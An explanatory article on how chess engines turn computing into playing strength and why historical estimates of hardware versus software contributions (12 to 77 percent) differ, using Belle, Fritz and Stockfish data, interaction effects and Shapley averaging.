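# Why hardware and software gains in chess engines cannot be cleanly separated

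## How a chess engine turns computing time into playing strength

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. In the mid-1960s, an early engine called MacHack played at about the level of an average club player, roughly 1500 on the Elo scale of playing strength. By 2011, the best engine had reached an estimated 3200, well above any human. Prost (2012) points out in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* that strength rose almost linearly between the two. Over the same years, computers became enormously faster and programmers found better ways to use them.

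One published estimate is that about 12 percent of the improvement in chess engines came from better software rather than better hardware. Another puts the figure at about 77 percent. Understanding why the estimates differ requires some knowledge of what an engine does with its computing time.

### From a position to a move

An engine begins by generating the legal moves in the current position, usually 30 to 40. It then generates the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. These continuations form a tree, and each position the engine visits is a node. One move by one side is a ply, and programmers measure search depth in plies.

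The tree soon grows too large to follow to the end of the game, so the engine stops partway and applies its evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives typical values in hundredths of a pawn: 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook, and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, with adjustments for mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Some current engines instead score positions with a type of small neural network called NNUE.

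The scores then pass back up the tree. Under a rule called minimax, each node takes the highest score among its continuations if the engine is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. The engine searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on until its time for the move runs out, then plays the best move it has found. That time depends on the time control, which is the thinking time allowed in the game.

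### Searching less of the tree

Much of the tree cannot affect the answer. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The numbers are scores from White's side.

```
            White to move
           /             \
       move A           move B
       /    \           /    \
     +3      +5       +2      ?
```

Black will answer A with the reply that leaves White at +3, so A is worth +3. The first reply to B leaves White at only +2, so B is worth at most +2, whatever the last position scores. The engine can therefore skip the last position and still correctly choose A.

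Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. The engine keeps track of alpha, the score White can already guarantee, and beta, the score Black can already hold White to. It stops searching a node once the score there falls outside this range. This gives the same result as a full minimax search, but the amount of work it saves depends on the order in which the engine examines the moves. If the engine had looked at B first in the example, it would have had to score all four positions.

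If every position has *m* moves, a full search to depth *d* ends in *m*^*d* positions. With the best move ordering, alpha-beta needs roughly the square root of that number. For 35 moves per position, this cuts 1.5 million positions to a couple of thousand at 4 plies, and about two trillion to a few million at 8 plies. The same programming idea therefore reduces the number of positions by a factor of several hundred in the shallower search and several hundred thousand in the deeper one, and a faster machine makes the deeper search practical.

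An engine also saves work by keeping its earlier results in memory, in a hash table. Different move orders often lead to the same position, and the engine can then look the position up instead of searching everything below it again.

The techniques described so far leave the result of a search essentially unchanged. Modern engines also use selective search, which examines some lines less thoroughly and occasionally misses something as a result. With late move reductions, an engine searches the first few moves on its list to full depth and the rest less deeply. With the null move, it lets one side move twice in a row. If the other side still has a good position after that, the line probably doesn't need to be searched further.

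The effect shows in the branching factor, the factor by which the number of nodes searched grows with each extra ply. Regan puts it at about 6 for alpha-beta with good move ordering, and under 2 when reductions are added. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine that has been among the strongest for years, report about 1.5 for version 15.1 in deep searches. They estimate that a plain minimax search would not get past depth 8 or perhaps 10, even at millions of positions per second.

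Search depth is then no longer a common measure. A nominal 30-ply search by Stockfish follows some lines well past 30 plies and drops most of the others early, and it can overlook a short forced mate that plain minimax would find. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, records how many nodes successive versions needed to reach each depth from the starting position. Version 10 needed about 7 times as many as version 17 at depth 20, 21 times as many at depth 30 and 338 times as many at depth 49. A ply of version 17 covers less than a ply of version 10, so the 338-fold difference overstates the gain in efficiency. Measuring how much the extra plies add to playing strength requires playing games.

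### What a rating measures

The Elo system turns results into numbers by way of one formula. If a player's rating is *x* points above the opponent's, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*x*/400))

At *x* = 100 this gives 0.64, the 64-to-36 split that *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) uses to explain the scale. At *x* = 200 it gives 0.76. Equal ratings give 0.5.

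Only differences between engsines' ratings are meaningful. A rating of 3200 is relative to a particular pool of opponents, time control and set of opening positions. Frequent draws also reduce the rating difference between two engines. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly the better engine, but its score is 58.5 percent, which the rating formula converts to a lead of about 60 points.

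### What a doubling buys

Each extra ply multiplies the work by the branching factor. At a branching factor of 6, one more ply requires about two and a half doublings of computing; at 1.5, a single doubling adds nearly two plies. A machine a thousand times faster therefore adds about 4 plies to the first program's search and 17 to the second's. The second program's plies are less thorough, as the Stockfish figures suggest, but the difference in depth still suggests that a thousandfold speedup may not be worth the same number of rating points to every program.

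Ken Thompson of Bell Labs made the first direct measurements of how much search depth adds to playing strength. He used Belle, his and Joe Condon's chess machine with custom circuits, which won the world computer championship in 1980. Thompson had Belle play itself, with one side searching a ply deeper and everything else the same. This is as close as one can get to changing the computing power without changing the program.

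In the first experiment, versions of Belle searching 3 to 8 plies each played the version one ply deeper in a 20-game match. The 3-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply version, which scored 5½ against the 5-ply version. The average gain was 246 rating points per ply. In the second experiment, Condon and Thompson played every version from 4 to 9 plies against every other, again in 20-game matches, and the average gain was 217 points per ply. These results fitted a rule of thumb of the time, 100 points per doubling of computation, since Belle's branching factor of roughly 5.5 meant that each extra ply required about two and a half doublings. Prost uses Belle to explain why historical ratings rose in a straight line. Computing power grew exponentially, but the search tree also grows exponentially with depth, so depth and strength rose steadily.

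Regan reads the second Belle experiment as showing that the gain per ply shrank beyond depth 7. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, sees at most a slight hint of this, and he seems to be right, because 20 games are too few to tell. The 5-ply version, for example, scored 14½ points out of 20, and by the error formula Heinz uses, the true difference could lie anywhere between about 20 and more than 400 rating points. Heinz thought each match needed at least 1,000 games, and found that none of the earlier self-play experiments in chess had enough games per match to support reliable conclusions.

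So Heinz ran his own experiment with Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine. It consisted of 14,650 games in seven matches, each between two versions of the engine whose search depths differed by one ply.

| Depths in plies | Score of the deeper version | Elo gain | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 71.5% | 159 | 30.5% |
| 7 against 6 | 72.5% | 169 | 35.5% |
| 8 against 7 | 68.8% | 137 | 40.4% |
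| 9 against 8 | 66.4% | 118 | 45.3% |
| 10 against 9 | 65.6% | 112 | 48.5% |
| 11 against 10 | 64.1% | 101 | 51.3% |
| 12 against 11 | 61.9% | 84 | 52.4% |

The decline is statistically solid, at least between the shallow and deep matches. It was measured on only one engine, Fritz, which kept its usual pruning and extensions switched on, so its plies are not directly comparable to Belle's. The gain shrank because the deeper version won fewer games and drew more, while its losses stayed at roughly 11 percent at every depth.

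That fits the belief most people hold that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. As both versions improve, the weaker one makes fewer mistakes serious enough to lose the game. Regan uses this to argue that playing strength has a ceiling. Suppose an engine could draw one game in ten against any opponent and lost the rest. Its score would be 5 percent, and by the Elo formula no opponent, however fast its computer, could stand more than about 510 points above it in games between the two.

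The same thing happens when one varies time instead of depth. According to *Useful data*, a 1 percent speedup brought Stockfish about 2.1 Elo points in games with 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, and 1.4 points in games six times as long. Better programs also gain less from the same extra time. In very fast games from one set of openings, a 20 percent time advantage added 38 points for Stockfish 7 and about 25 for Stockfish 15. Most of that drop came after version 12; earlier versions gained about equally. The Elo gain from doubling computing time therefore depends on how much computing the engine already has and on which program is running.

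### What "hardware" can mean

A machine can also be faster in several ways, and programs do not all benefit equally from them. The simplest is a higher clock speed. Doing the same operations at a higher rate speeds up old and new programs by roughly the same factor.

Word length, the number of bits a processor handles at once, benefits some programs more than others. A chessboard has 64 squares, so on a 64-bit processor a single word can record the location of, say, all the white pawns, and a few operations on such words can work out where a rook may go. Programmers had discussed this representation, the bitboard, since the late 1950s, and Regan notes that 64-bit processors gave it a decisive advantage. Special instructions also help some programs more than others. POPCNT, for example, counts the bits set to 1 in a word, which is very useful to programs that use bitboards. Vector instructions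 apply one operation to many numbers at once, and help programs that arrange their arithmetic to suit.

Memory affects playing strength through the hash table, and the effect grows the longer the engine searches. When Stockfish's testers cut the table from 64 megabytes to 1, the engine lost about 48 points in games of one minute per side with small increments and about 94 in games four times as long.

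Extra processor cores help only as far as a program can divide its search among them. In one-minute games, Stockfish gained 179 points from running on eight threads instead of one, and 218 from having eight times as long on a single thread. The layout of memory can also matter. A change in Stockfish 17 made the engine up to 2.8 times faster on some large machines but no faster on typical home computers.

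The chess machine Belle generated moves and scored positions in purpose-built circuits. Its speed rose from about 5,000 positions per second in 1978 to more than 100,000 in 1980 as its builders moved more of the work from software into circuits. Whether that counts as a hardware or a software gain is partly a matter of taste, since the circuits embodied chess-programming ideas. Graphics processors (GPUs) also make the two hard to separate, because how much a GPU adds to playing strength depends on the engine. Stockfish does not use one during play, because its network takes under a microsecond per position and its alpha-beta search does not suit a GPU. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a much larger network, evaluates positions in batches and needs a GPU to play at full strength.

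Nodes per second, the usual measure of engine speed, depends on both the computer and the program, so it cannot separate hardware gains from software gains. Stockfish 17.1 includes a test that rates a computer in these units, but a program with a slower evaluation function would search fewer nodes per second on the same machine.

Software gains sometimes stay fairly steady as games get longer. From Stockfish 7 to 8, 8 to 9 and 9 to 10, the improvement was 96, 58 and 71 points in ten-second games and 100, 69 and 66 in one-minute games. Between versions 14 and 17, whether the gain holds steady depends on how it is measured. From openings that favour one side, version 17 led by about 165 points at both speeds. From more balanced openings, its lead fell from 108 points in the shorter games to 72 in the longer ones. Version 14 needed about 6 times as much time to match version 17 in the shorter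 games, and 16 times as much in the longer ones.

Credit for stronger play could be divided cleanly between hardware and software only if a new program beat the old one by the same margin on an old computer as on a new one. This would have to hold for every kind of hardware difference between the two computers.

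## Why a gain with two causes may have no single division

To see when a gain can be divided cleanly, let S(program, machine) be the playing strength of a program on a machine. With an old and a new version of each, there are four strengths.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | S(old, old) | S(old, new) |
| New program | S(new, old) | S(new, new) |

Over time, chess engines moved from the top left of this table to the bottom right. Filling in the other two corners requires cross-run tests, which put the old program on the new machine or the new program on the old one.

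Suppose the machine changes first. The hardware gain is then S(old, new) − S(old, old), and the new program supplies the rest. If the program changes first, the hardware gain is S(new, new) − S(new, old). Both routes start and finish at the same strengths, so the total is the same, but the two figures for hardware may differ. The difference between them is called the interaction:

interaction = S(new, new) − S(new, old) − S(old, new) + S(old, old)

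The interaction is the part of the joint gain that neither change would have produced alone. It is positive when the new program gains more strength from the new machine than the old program does, and negative when the two improvements partly overlap. The software gain measured on the new machine differs from the gain measured on the old one by the same amount. When the interaction is zero, the order of the changes makes no difference and each cause has one share. Otherwise, any division into two shares has to assign the interaction by convention, even if the strengths of all four combinations of program and machine are known exactly.

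### A worked example

A simple model of search depth shows how large the effect can be. If each extra ply multiplies the nodes searched by a constant branching factor, then nodes = (branching factor)^depth, and so

depth = ln(nodes) / ln(branching factor)

The Stockfish project defines the branching factor by the same relation, according to a repost of its measurements in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023). Suppose a new machine raises the number of nodes a program can search per move from 100,000 to 100 million, while better pruning lowers the branching factor from 3 to 2.

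These round numbers are of the right order. The Chessprogramming wiki puts the branching factor below 3 for programs with modern pruning, and near or below 2 for strong ones. In the 2013 forum post *Branching Factor of top engines*, Laskos measured seven engines on 30 middlegame positions. The average branching factor was 2.51 for Shredder 6, from 2002, and 1.61 for Stockfish 3, one of the top engines of 2013.

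The model gives these depths in plies:

| | 100,000 nodes | 100 million nodes | Gain from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching factor 3 | 10.5 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| Branching factor 2 | 16.6 | 26.6 | 10.0 |
| Gain from the program | 6.1 | 9.8 | |

The total gain is 16.1 plies. If the hardware changes first, it adds 6.3 plies, or 39 percent of the gain. If it changes last, it adds 10.0 plies, or 62 percent. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether hardware or software produced most of the gain.

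The interaction is 3.7 plies, or 23 percent of the total. It arises because depth is ln(nodes) multiplied by 1/ln(branching factor), like the area of a rectangle with those two sides. A faster machine lengthens one side and better pruning lengthens the other. Each change alone adds a strip of area, and the interaction is the corner between the strips, which is added only when both sides grow.

A division based on history depends partly on when people had their ideas. Real programs and machines improved by turns, in many small steps, and one could credit each step to whichever of the two had changed. In this model, as long as neither ever gets worse, hardware then gets credit for between 39 and 62 percent of the gain. Its share is close to 62 percent if most of the pruning ideas came before the fast machines and close to 39 percent if they came afterwards, even though the final programs and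 machines are identical in both cases.

Another measure of a program's improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing the old program would need to match the new one at a given strength. To match the old program on the old machine, the new program needs about 1,400 nodes instead of 100,000, a gain of about 70 times. To match the new program on the new machine, the old program needs about 4.8 trillion nodes instead of 100 million, a gain of about 48,000 times. Each extra ply triples the old program's work but only doubles the new program's, so the gain grows by half with every ply. The gap between the node counts of Stockfish 10 and 17 also widened with depth in this way.

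### What the model leaves out

Real branching factors vary with search depth. Applying the formula to the node counts in *Useful data* gives Stockfish 17 a branching factor of 2.3 at depth 10, 1.9 or 2.0 at depth 20 and 1.6 at depth 36. The figures for Stockfish 10 are 2.8, 2.1 and 1.8. The newer version has the lower value at all three depths, which fits the model's assumption, but both versions' values fall as the search deepens. A faster machine searches deeper, so it lowers a program's average branching factor even when the program is unchanged.

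More seriously, the model counts a ply of the new program as equal to a ply of the old one, although heavier pruning makes the new program's search less thorough at each ply. In the discussion of Laskos's figures, a developer of the engine Komodo wrote that simple changes would lower Komodo's branching factor with very little effect on its rating. The formula would count such a change as a software gain of several plies. Another participant pointed out that the depth an engine reports covers only the main search, while its node count includes the captures it follows beyond that depth.

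The Komodo developer also suspected that programs with low branching factors gain more from extra computing, which would be a positive interaction in playing strength. He said his team was far from proving this and that a proper test would take a huge amount of computing.

When the gain is measured in playing strength rather than plies, the falling value of each ply also matters. *Useful data* records tests in which Stockfish gained 191 Elo points when it searched 8 plies instead of 7, 89 points for 12 instead of 11, and 52 points for 18 instead of 17. This decline can reverse the pattern that the example showed in plies. Suppose every ply up to depth 16 is worth 100 points and every later one 30. The total gain is then about 870 points. Hardware accounts for 66 percent of it if the machine changes first and 34 percent if it changes last. Either improvement alone is enough to get past depth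 16, so whichever comes second adds only plies worth 30 points each, and the interaction is negative.

The example shows that order can matter a great deal, but not which order favours hardware in real chess. That depends on how quickly the value of a ply falls and on how much the newer program's plies are worth compared with the older one's.

### Software for bigger computers

Part of the gap between 70 and 48,000 exists because programmers write for the machines they have. Paul Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) splits progress into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He thought public information was enough to separate the first two, but not to measure the adaptation. He offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would measure it.

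His design takes two leading engines from very different times, each with the kind of machine its programmers had in mind. His suggestions were the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship and the version of Stockfish that won Season 20 of TCEC, an online championship for engines. They would play two matches:

- The old engine runs on its own hardware, and the experimenter finds how little computing the new engine needs to beat it. This measures how much software has improved at the task the old engine was built for.
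- The new engine runs on its own hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computing the old engine needs to beat it. This measures the same improvement together with adaptation to the larger machine.

Christiano imagined that the new engine might win with 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware. Similarly, in the worked example, the new program matches the old one using about 1.4 percent of the old hardware, or roughly one-seventieth, while the old program needs 48,000 times the new hardware. Dividing 48,000 by 70 leaves a factor of nearly 700 for adaptation. Someone who ran only one match, or tested at some speed in between, would report a single figure for "software progress" and could not tell how much of it depended on the machine.

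Under the proposal, the modern engine in the small-machine match should be whichever one plays best with very little computing power, even if a different engine plays the other match. This avoids penalising modern programmers for a program that was never designed for 1995 hardware, but the test then compares the best available programs of two periods rather than two particular programs. If few people still write engines for tiny machines, the result understates what modern programmers could achieve on them. The tests on old hardware also have to match the old machine's memory. Anything that took more computing to prepare than the old engine's makers had available, such as large endgame tables or learned evaluation rules, should be left out or at least measured separately.

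In the comments on the post, hippke proposed testing a 1997 engine and a 2021 engine on a PC from each year, which is the two-by-two table. Christiano asked for fuller data: the nodes per second of each engine on each machine, and a curve of Elo against nodes per move for each engine, with the old amount of memory and with the new. Those curves would be more useful than any percentage split, because a reader could use them to work out the gain at any machine speed within the range tested, whether the hardware or the software is changed first.

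Even the figure for "better software" depends on the starting point. If the old machine in the worked example searched only 1,000 nodes per move, the new program's compute-equivalent gain on it would be 13 instead of 70. The match on old hardware therefore measures improvement at the scale of 1995 hardware. With an earlier starting date, some of that improvement would count as adaptation.

### Settling on one figure

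A researcher who needs a single number can get one by testing every program on the same reference machine. This gives a well-defined software gain, and it is the right measure for someone who owns that machine and wants to know which program to install. In the worked example, the gain is 6.1 plies on the old machine, 9.8 on the new one and about 8 on a machine halfway between them in doublings. However, subtracting this gain from the total and attributing the remainder to hardware is a problem, because the choice of reference machine determines the order in which the two gains are counted. With the old machine as the reference, software is counted first, and the remainder is what the faster machine adds to the *new* program.

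Fixing a target strength gives the same two hardware shares as the table, depending on the target. The new machine in the example is a thousand times faster, which is about 10 doublings. If the target is the old program's original strength, the software gain of 70 times is worth about 6 more doublings, and hardware's share is 62 percent. If the target is the new program's strength on the new machine, software is worth 15.5 doublings, and hardware's share drops to 39 percent.

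*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates how fast better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a program that recognises images. The answer depends heavily on the target, since the requirement halved every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60 percent but every 0.7 months for 88 percent. An old method can reach an easy target with modest extra computing, so the new method looks less important. If the target is hard, the old method may need an impractical amount of computing, and the new one seems to explain nearly all of the gain. If the old method levels off below the target, no amount of computing is enough, and the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

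Stockfish showed a milder version of this. To match version 17, version 14 needed a larger multiple of version 17's thinking time in long games than in short ones. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore incomplete unless it states the playing strength or the budget of one of the engines.

One can average each cause's share over all possible orders instead of picking one. This average is called the Shapley value, and it comes from game theory, where it is used to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Erdil and Besiroglu used it because the shares they calculated depended on which input they changed first. Their three inputs (algorithms, computing and data) can be changed in six orders. Across pairs of older and newer image-recognition models, the average share for algorithms ranged from about 25 to 71 percent. The chess example has two orders, and hardware's average share is 50.5 percent.

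The averaged shares always add up to the whole, and the rule favours neither cause. What it conceals is easier to see when one writes out the calculation for two causes:

hardware share = 1/2 + [S(old, new) − S(new, old)] / (2 × total gain)

The share differs from one half only when the two mixed combinations, the old program on the new machine and the new program on the old machine, perform differently. If hardware and software each add 500 points independently, each gets 50 percent of the credit. Each also gets 50 percent if neither upgrade gains anything alone but the two together gain 1,000 points. A buyer who upgraded only one would get half the gain in the first case and nothing in the second.

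The average also depends on how finely one divides the causes. Suppose a gain appears only when a new program, a faster processor and more memory are all in place. If processor and memory count together as "hardware", hardware gets half the gain. If they count separately, each of the three causes gets a third, so hardware's total is two thirds. Anyone who applies the rule to engines faces this choice, because a chess computer can improve in speed, word length, memory and number of cores. The average is a reasonable summary if the size of the interaction appears next to it, but it is a poor substitute for the four strengths.

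### Changing the scale

The interaction in the example appears when search depth is measured in plies, but it disappears on a logarithmic scale. The faster machine multiplies depth by 1.60 with either program, and the better program multiplies it by 1.58 on either machine. Each improvement therefore adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of depth, and hardware's share of the gain is 50.5 percent whichever improvement comes first.

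This objection is correct, so an interaction in plies or Elo points is not enough to show that two causes are inseparable. It does not settle whether the logarithm is a sensible scale for chess. Elo points would follow the logarithm of depth if the value of a ply fell in inverse proportion to depth, so that the twelfth ply was worth about half as much as the sixth. The self-play results for Fritz come close to that. Stockfish's gains fall much faster, from 186 points for the ninth ply to 52 for the eighteenth. If both programs in the example followed Stockfish's pattern, the interaction in Elo would be negative.

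Removing the interaction does not always produce a definite share either. With only four combinations, and improvements that help in every case, there are always many scales that keep the four strengths in the same order and have no interaction. In the example, the old program on the new machine reaches 16.8 plies and the new program on the old machine 16.6, so every such scale gives hardware more than half of the gain. One scale gives it 51 percent and another 90. Testing more programs and machines would narrow the choice, since one scale would have to fit all of them. The compute-equivalent gains stay at 70 and 48,000 on every scale, because they depend only on which combinations are equally strong.

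Researchers who measure progress in training language models run into the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of computing at every scale, and notes that there was too little data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less computing than an older design, the LSTM, to reach one level of prediction error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, the paper estimates a combined gain of 3,360 times from all the improvements it studied. Two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88 percent of that gain, measured in logarithms. The total is very uncertain, since changing the assumed difference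 between the two designs' scaling rates by a quarter gives totals from 485 to about 36,000 times. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two formulas for capability *C*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the amount of computing used in training. In the product *C* = *A* × *T*, a better algorithm raises capability by the same proportion at any level of computing, and taking logarithms separates the two causes. In the bottleneck *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, raising *A* above *T* adds nothing until *T* rises too. Rescaling *C* cannot remove that interaction, because the same improvement in algorithms is worth nothing with little computing and something with more.

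The clearest case of an interaction that no change of scale can remove is a rank reversal, in which program A beats program B on one machine and loses to it on another. The worked example produces one if the new program still has a branching factor of 2 but takes a hundred times as long over each position. On the old machine, the new program then reaches 10.0 plies and the old program 10.5. On the new machine, the new program reaches 19.9 and the old program 16.8. If the machine changes first, the new program accounts for about a third of the total gain. If the program changes first, it reduces the search depth, so its share is −5 percent and the hardware's is 105 percent.

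No scale that keeps stronger combinations above weaker ones can remove the interaction, because it would have to show the new program ahead by the same amount on both machines, when the program is behind on one and ahead on the other. Erdil and Besiroglu give an equivalent example from the theory of algorithms. A method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of a problem can be slower on small problems than one whose time grows with the square of the size, if the first method has enough fixed overhead. The method that is faster on large problems is then the wrong one to use on a computer that can handle only small ones.

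Chess shows at least a hint of such a reversal. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* compared Stockfish 13 using its NNUE network with Stockfish 13 using the older, hand-written evaluation function. Below about 700 to 800 nodes per move, the older function played as well as the network and sometimes better. At 64 million nodes, the network was ahead by about 100 Elo points and could match the older function with a sixteenth of the nodes. The older function also ran about twice as fast, so its advantage in very short searches should have been clearer with equal thinking time. But 800 nodes is a tiny search, which even Belle in 1978 would have finished in about a sixth of a second.

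## Estimates from the historical record of engines and machines

The easiest evidence to obtain comes from games already played. Ratings for chess engines go back to the 1960s, and many of those engines also have recorded speeds. Nearly all of these records are for old programs on old machines or new programs on new ones. Estimating how much of the gain came from hardware and how much from software therefore requires assumptions about how old programs would perform on new machines and new programs on old ones.

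### Strength against speed, 1957 to 2019

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess along with Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 at the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship. Up to 2006 they took results from games between computers and humans, and after that from the championship, where engines play each other. For 31 programs they fitted a straight line:

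Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(computing power)

Ten times the computing power goes with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. Computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in ratings, in the statistical sense that the programs lie fairly close to the fitted line. Thompson and colleagues attribute the other 12 percent to everything else, such as better algorithms that do not depend on computing power, and this is the 12 percent estimate for software.

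The 12 percent reflects how much programs of the same speed differ from one another, typically by about 180 points either side of the line. Software that improves steadily while machines get steadily faster produces no such scatter, so the 12 percent does not measure progress.

The paper's averages show how much of the programmers' contribution this can hide. Engines gained 37.6 Elo points a year, while their computing power grew by 38 percent a year, or 0.14 on the base-10 logarithmic scale. If a doubling of speed is worth 50 points, faster machines supplied about 23 points a year and better programs about 14. If both gains were steady, every engine would lie exactly on a line with a slope of 37.6 / 0.14, or about 270 points per tenfold increase in computing power. Computing power would then statistically explain all of the variation in ratings, even though better programs supplied 38 percent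 of the gain.

The unexplained 12 percent also changes for reasons unrelated to programmers' work. It rose to 20 percent when Thompson and colleagues refitted the same 31 programs using the logarithm of the rating. They found a slope of 246 points in Go, almost the same as in chess, but computing power explained only 49 percent of the variation.

Multiplying the slope by the growth in computing power comes closer to measuring computing's share of progress. The result is 34 points a year, or 90 percent of the total, but this assumes that the whole slope is due to the machines. The Deep Blue team, when planning the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, expected 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed. Thompson and colleagues cite this as similar to their own figure of 242, but using 200 instead raises the share left for software from 10 percent to about 26 percent.

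### Positions per second as a measure of hardware

Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in arithmetic operations per second for Go and weather forecasting, but in positions examined per second for chess. If a programmer makes a chess engine run twice as fast on the same computer, its "computing power" therefore doubles, and the 73-point gain predicted by the fitted line counts as a gain from computing.

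The measure can also err in the other direction. For example, it would count Stockfish's switch to the slower NNUE network as a loss of computing power. Selective search has little effect on positions per second, so its benefits appear partly in the scatter and, to the extent that pruning improved as machines got faster, partly in the slope.

In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues credit half or more of all improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". That wording is fair, but it groups bigger computers with the software adapted to them, and Christiano's proposed experiment was meant to separate the two. The paper also cites a test suggesting that a modern program on a single PC from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed to search 200 million positions per second to do that. Such a result is hard to reconcile with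 a software share of one eighth.

A smaller problem is that the paper gives the increase in computing power as a factor of 10⁸ in one place and 140 in another. Growth of 38 percent a year from 1957 to 2019 multiplies computing power by several hundred million, so the larger figure fits the data better.

### The case for a causal reading

Thompson and colleagues accept that two series rising together would not normally show that one caused the other, so they rely on experiments in each field. For example, the US weather agency can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves, and the results help decide whether it gets money for a faster computer.

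Their second argument is that people paid for the computing. Spending on machines rose across the five fields even though computing was getting cheaper, and owners would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on something that did not help. They say chess after 1997 may be an exception. The cost of chess machines peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, so engine developers may have had less reason to prove that extra computing was worth the money.

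The self-play matches with Belle and Fritz show directly that faster machines make chess engines stronger, but these arguments cannot establish the size of the effect. An experiment that speeds up one program measures only what that program gains, and the slope of 242 points also includes the effects of any other differences between fast and slow engines. Spending on faster machines cannot establish the size either, because buyers would pay just as readily if much of a machine's value came from new programs written to exploit it.

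### Subtracting the hardware

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated the total gain in chess engines' strength, subtracted the gain expected from faster hardware, and attributed the rest to software. It found that engines had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Grace described the estimates of hardware's contribution as very noisy but consistent with about half of the total gain.

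The noise comes mainly from uncertainty about how many rating points a doubling of hardware is worth. Grace cites David Levy and Monroe Newborn, who estimated that an engine needs six times the speed to search one level deeper. If each level adds 200 points, as it did for Belle, a doubling of speed is worth about 77 points. Comparisons between versions of the engine Rybka suggested that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points. According to forum folklore, doubling processor speed adds 60 points and doubling the number of processors adds 40.

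The table shows the share left for software under several assumptions. The first two columns use Grace's 50 points a year, with computing power doubling every two years or every 18 months. The last column uses Thompson and colleagues' averages of 37.6 points a year and a doubling roughly every 26 months.

| Value of a doubling | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 18 months | Averages for 1957 to 2019 |
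|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 70 points | 30% | 7% | 13% |
| 100 points | 0% | −33% | −24% |

All three values for a doubling have some support, and they put software's share of the gain anywhere from half to below zero. A negative share would mean that programs had got worse, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Levy and Newborn argued that historical ratings confirmed 200 points per level, because between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about that much for each level that faster hardware added. Grace objected that this would leave roughly no software progress in eleven years, which she found implausible. As a check, she pointed out that Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, on equivalent hardware.

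The high values may be partly due to how people measured them. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, suggested that self-play, which Ken Thompson used with Belle, could exaggerate the benefit of extra speed. This is plausible, because an engine playing its own copy differs from it only in how deep it searches. At 35 points per doubling, software's share in the first column would be 65 percent.

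The total rating gain per year is also uncertain. Kaufman (2021), in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, reported that rating differences from the usual lists shrank by about a third when he tested the engines against Leela Chess Zero. If the total falls from 50 points a year to 33 while hardware's contribution stays at 25, software's share drops from half to about a quarter. If the rating gain from each hardware doubling also shrinks by a third, software's share stays at half. Subtracting hardware's contribution from the total therefore makes sense only when both were measured against the same kind of opponent, which is often not the case in the historical literature.

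A single value for the strength gained from faster hardware should not be used for the whole period, because each extra ply adds less strength as the search deepens. A value measured on slow machines overstates hardware's contribution to recent progress, and one measured on fast machines understates its contribution to early progress.

Grace called her report "a collection of first glances" and warned that its figures for progress were often likely to be optimistic, since people tend to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) repeats that warning. Her overall finding for the six fields, that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, still appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). This range corresponds to a software share of between a third and a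 half.

### One jump with two causes

A jump in chess engine ratings in 2008 shows, on a small scale, how hard it is to separate hardware gains from software gains. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has published engine ratings since 1984. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the SSDF's top rating rose fairly regularly until 2018, apart from the 2008 jump, which was worth about four years of normal progress.

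Around the end of that year, the SSDF moved some of its programs to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Deep Rybka 3 took the lead at the same time. Judging by the SSDF's figures alone, either event could explain the jump.

Grace could separate the hardware and software gains only because two other rating lists also jumped, although their testers had not changed hardware, which suggested a real gain from Rybka. The SSDF's jump exceeded the others by about 120 points, the same amount that the average SSDF program gained, and Grace attributed this excess to the new machine.

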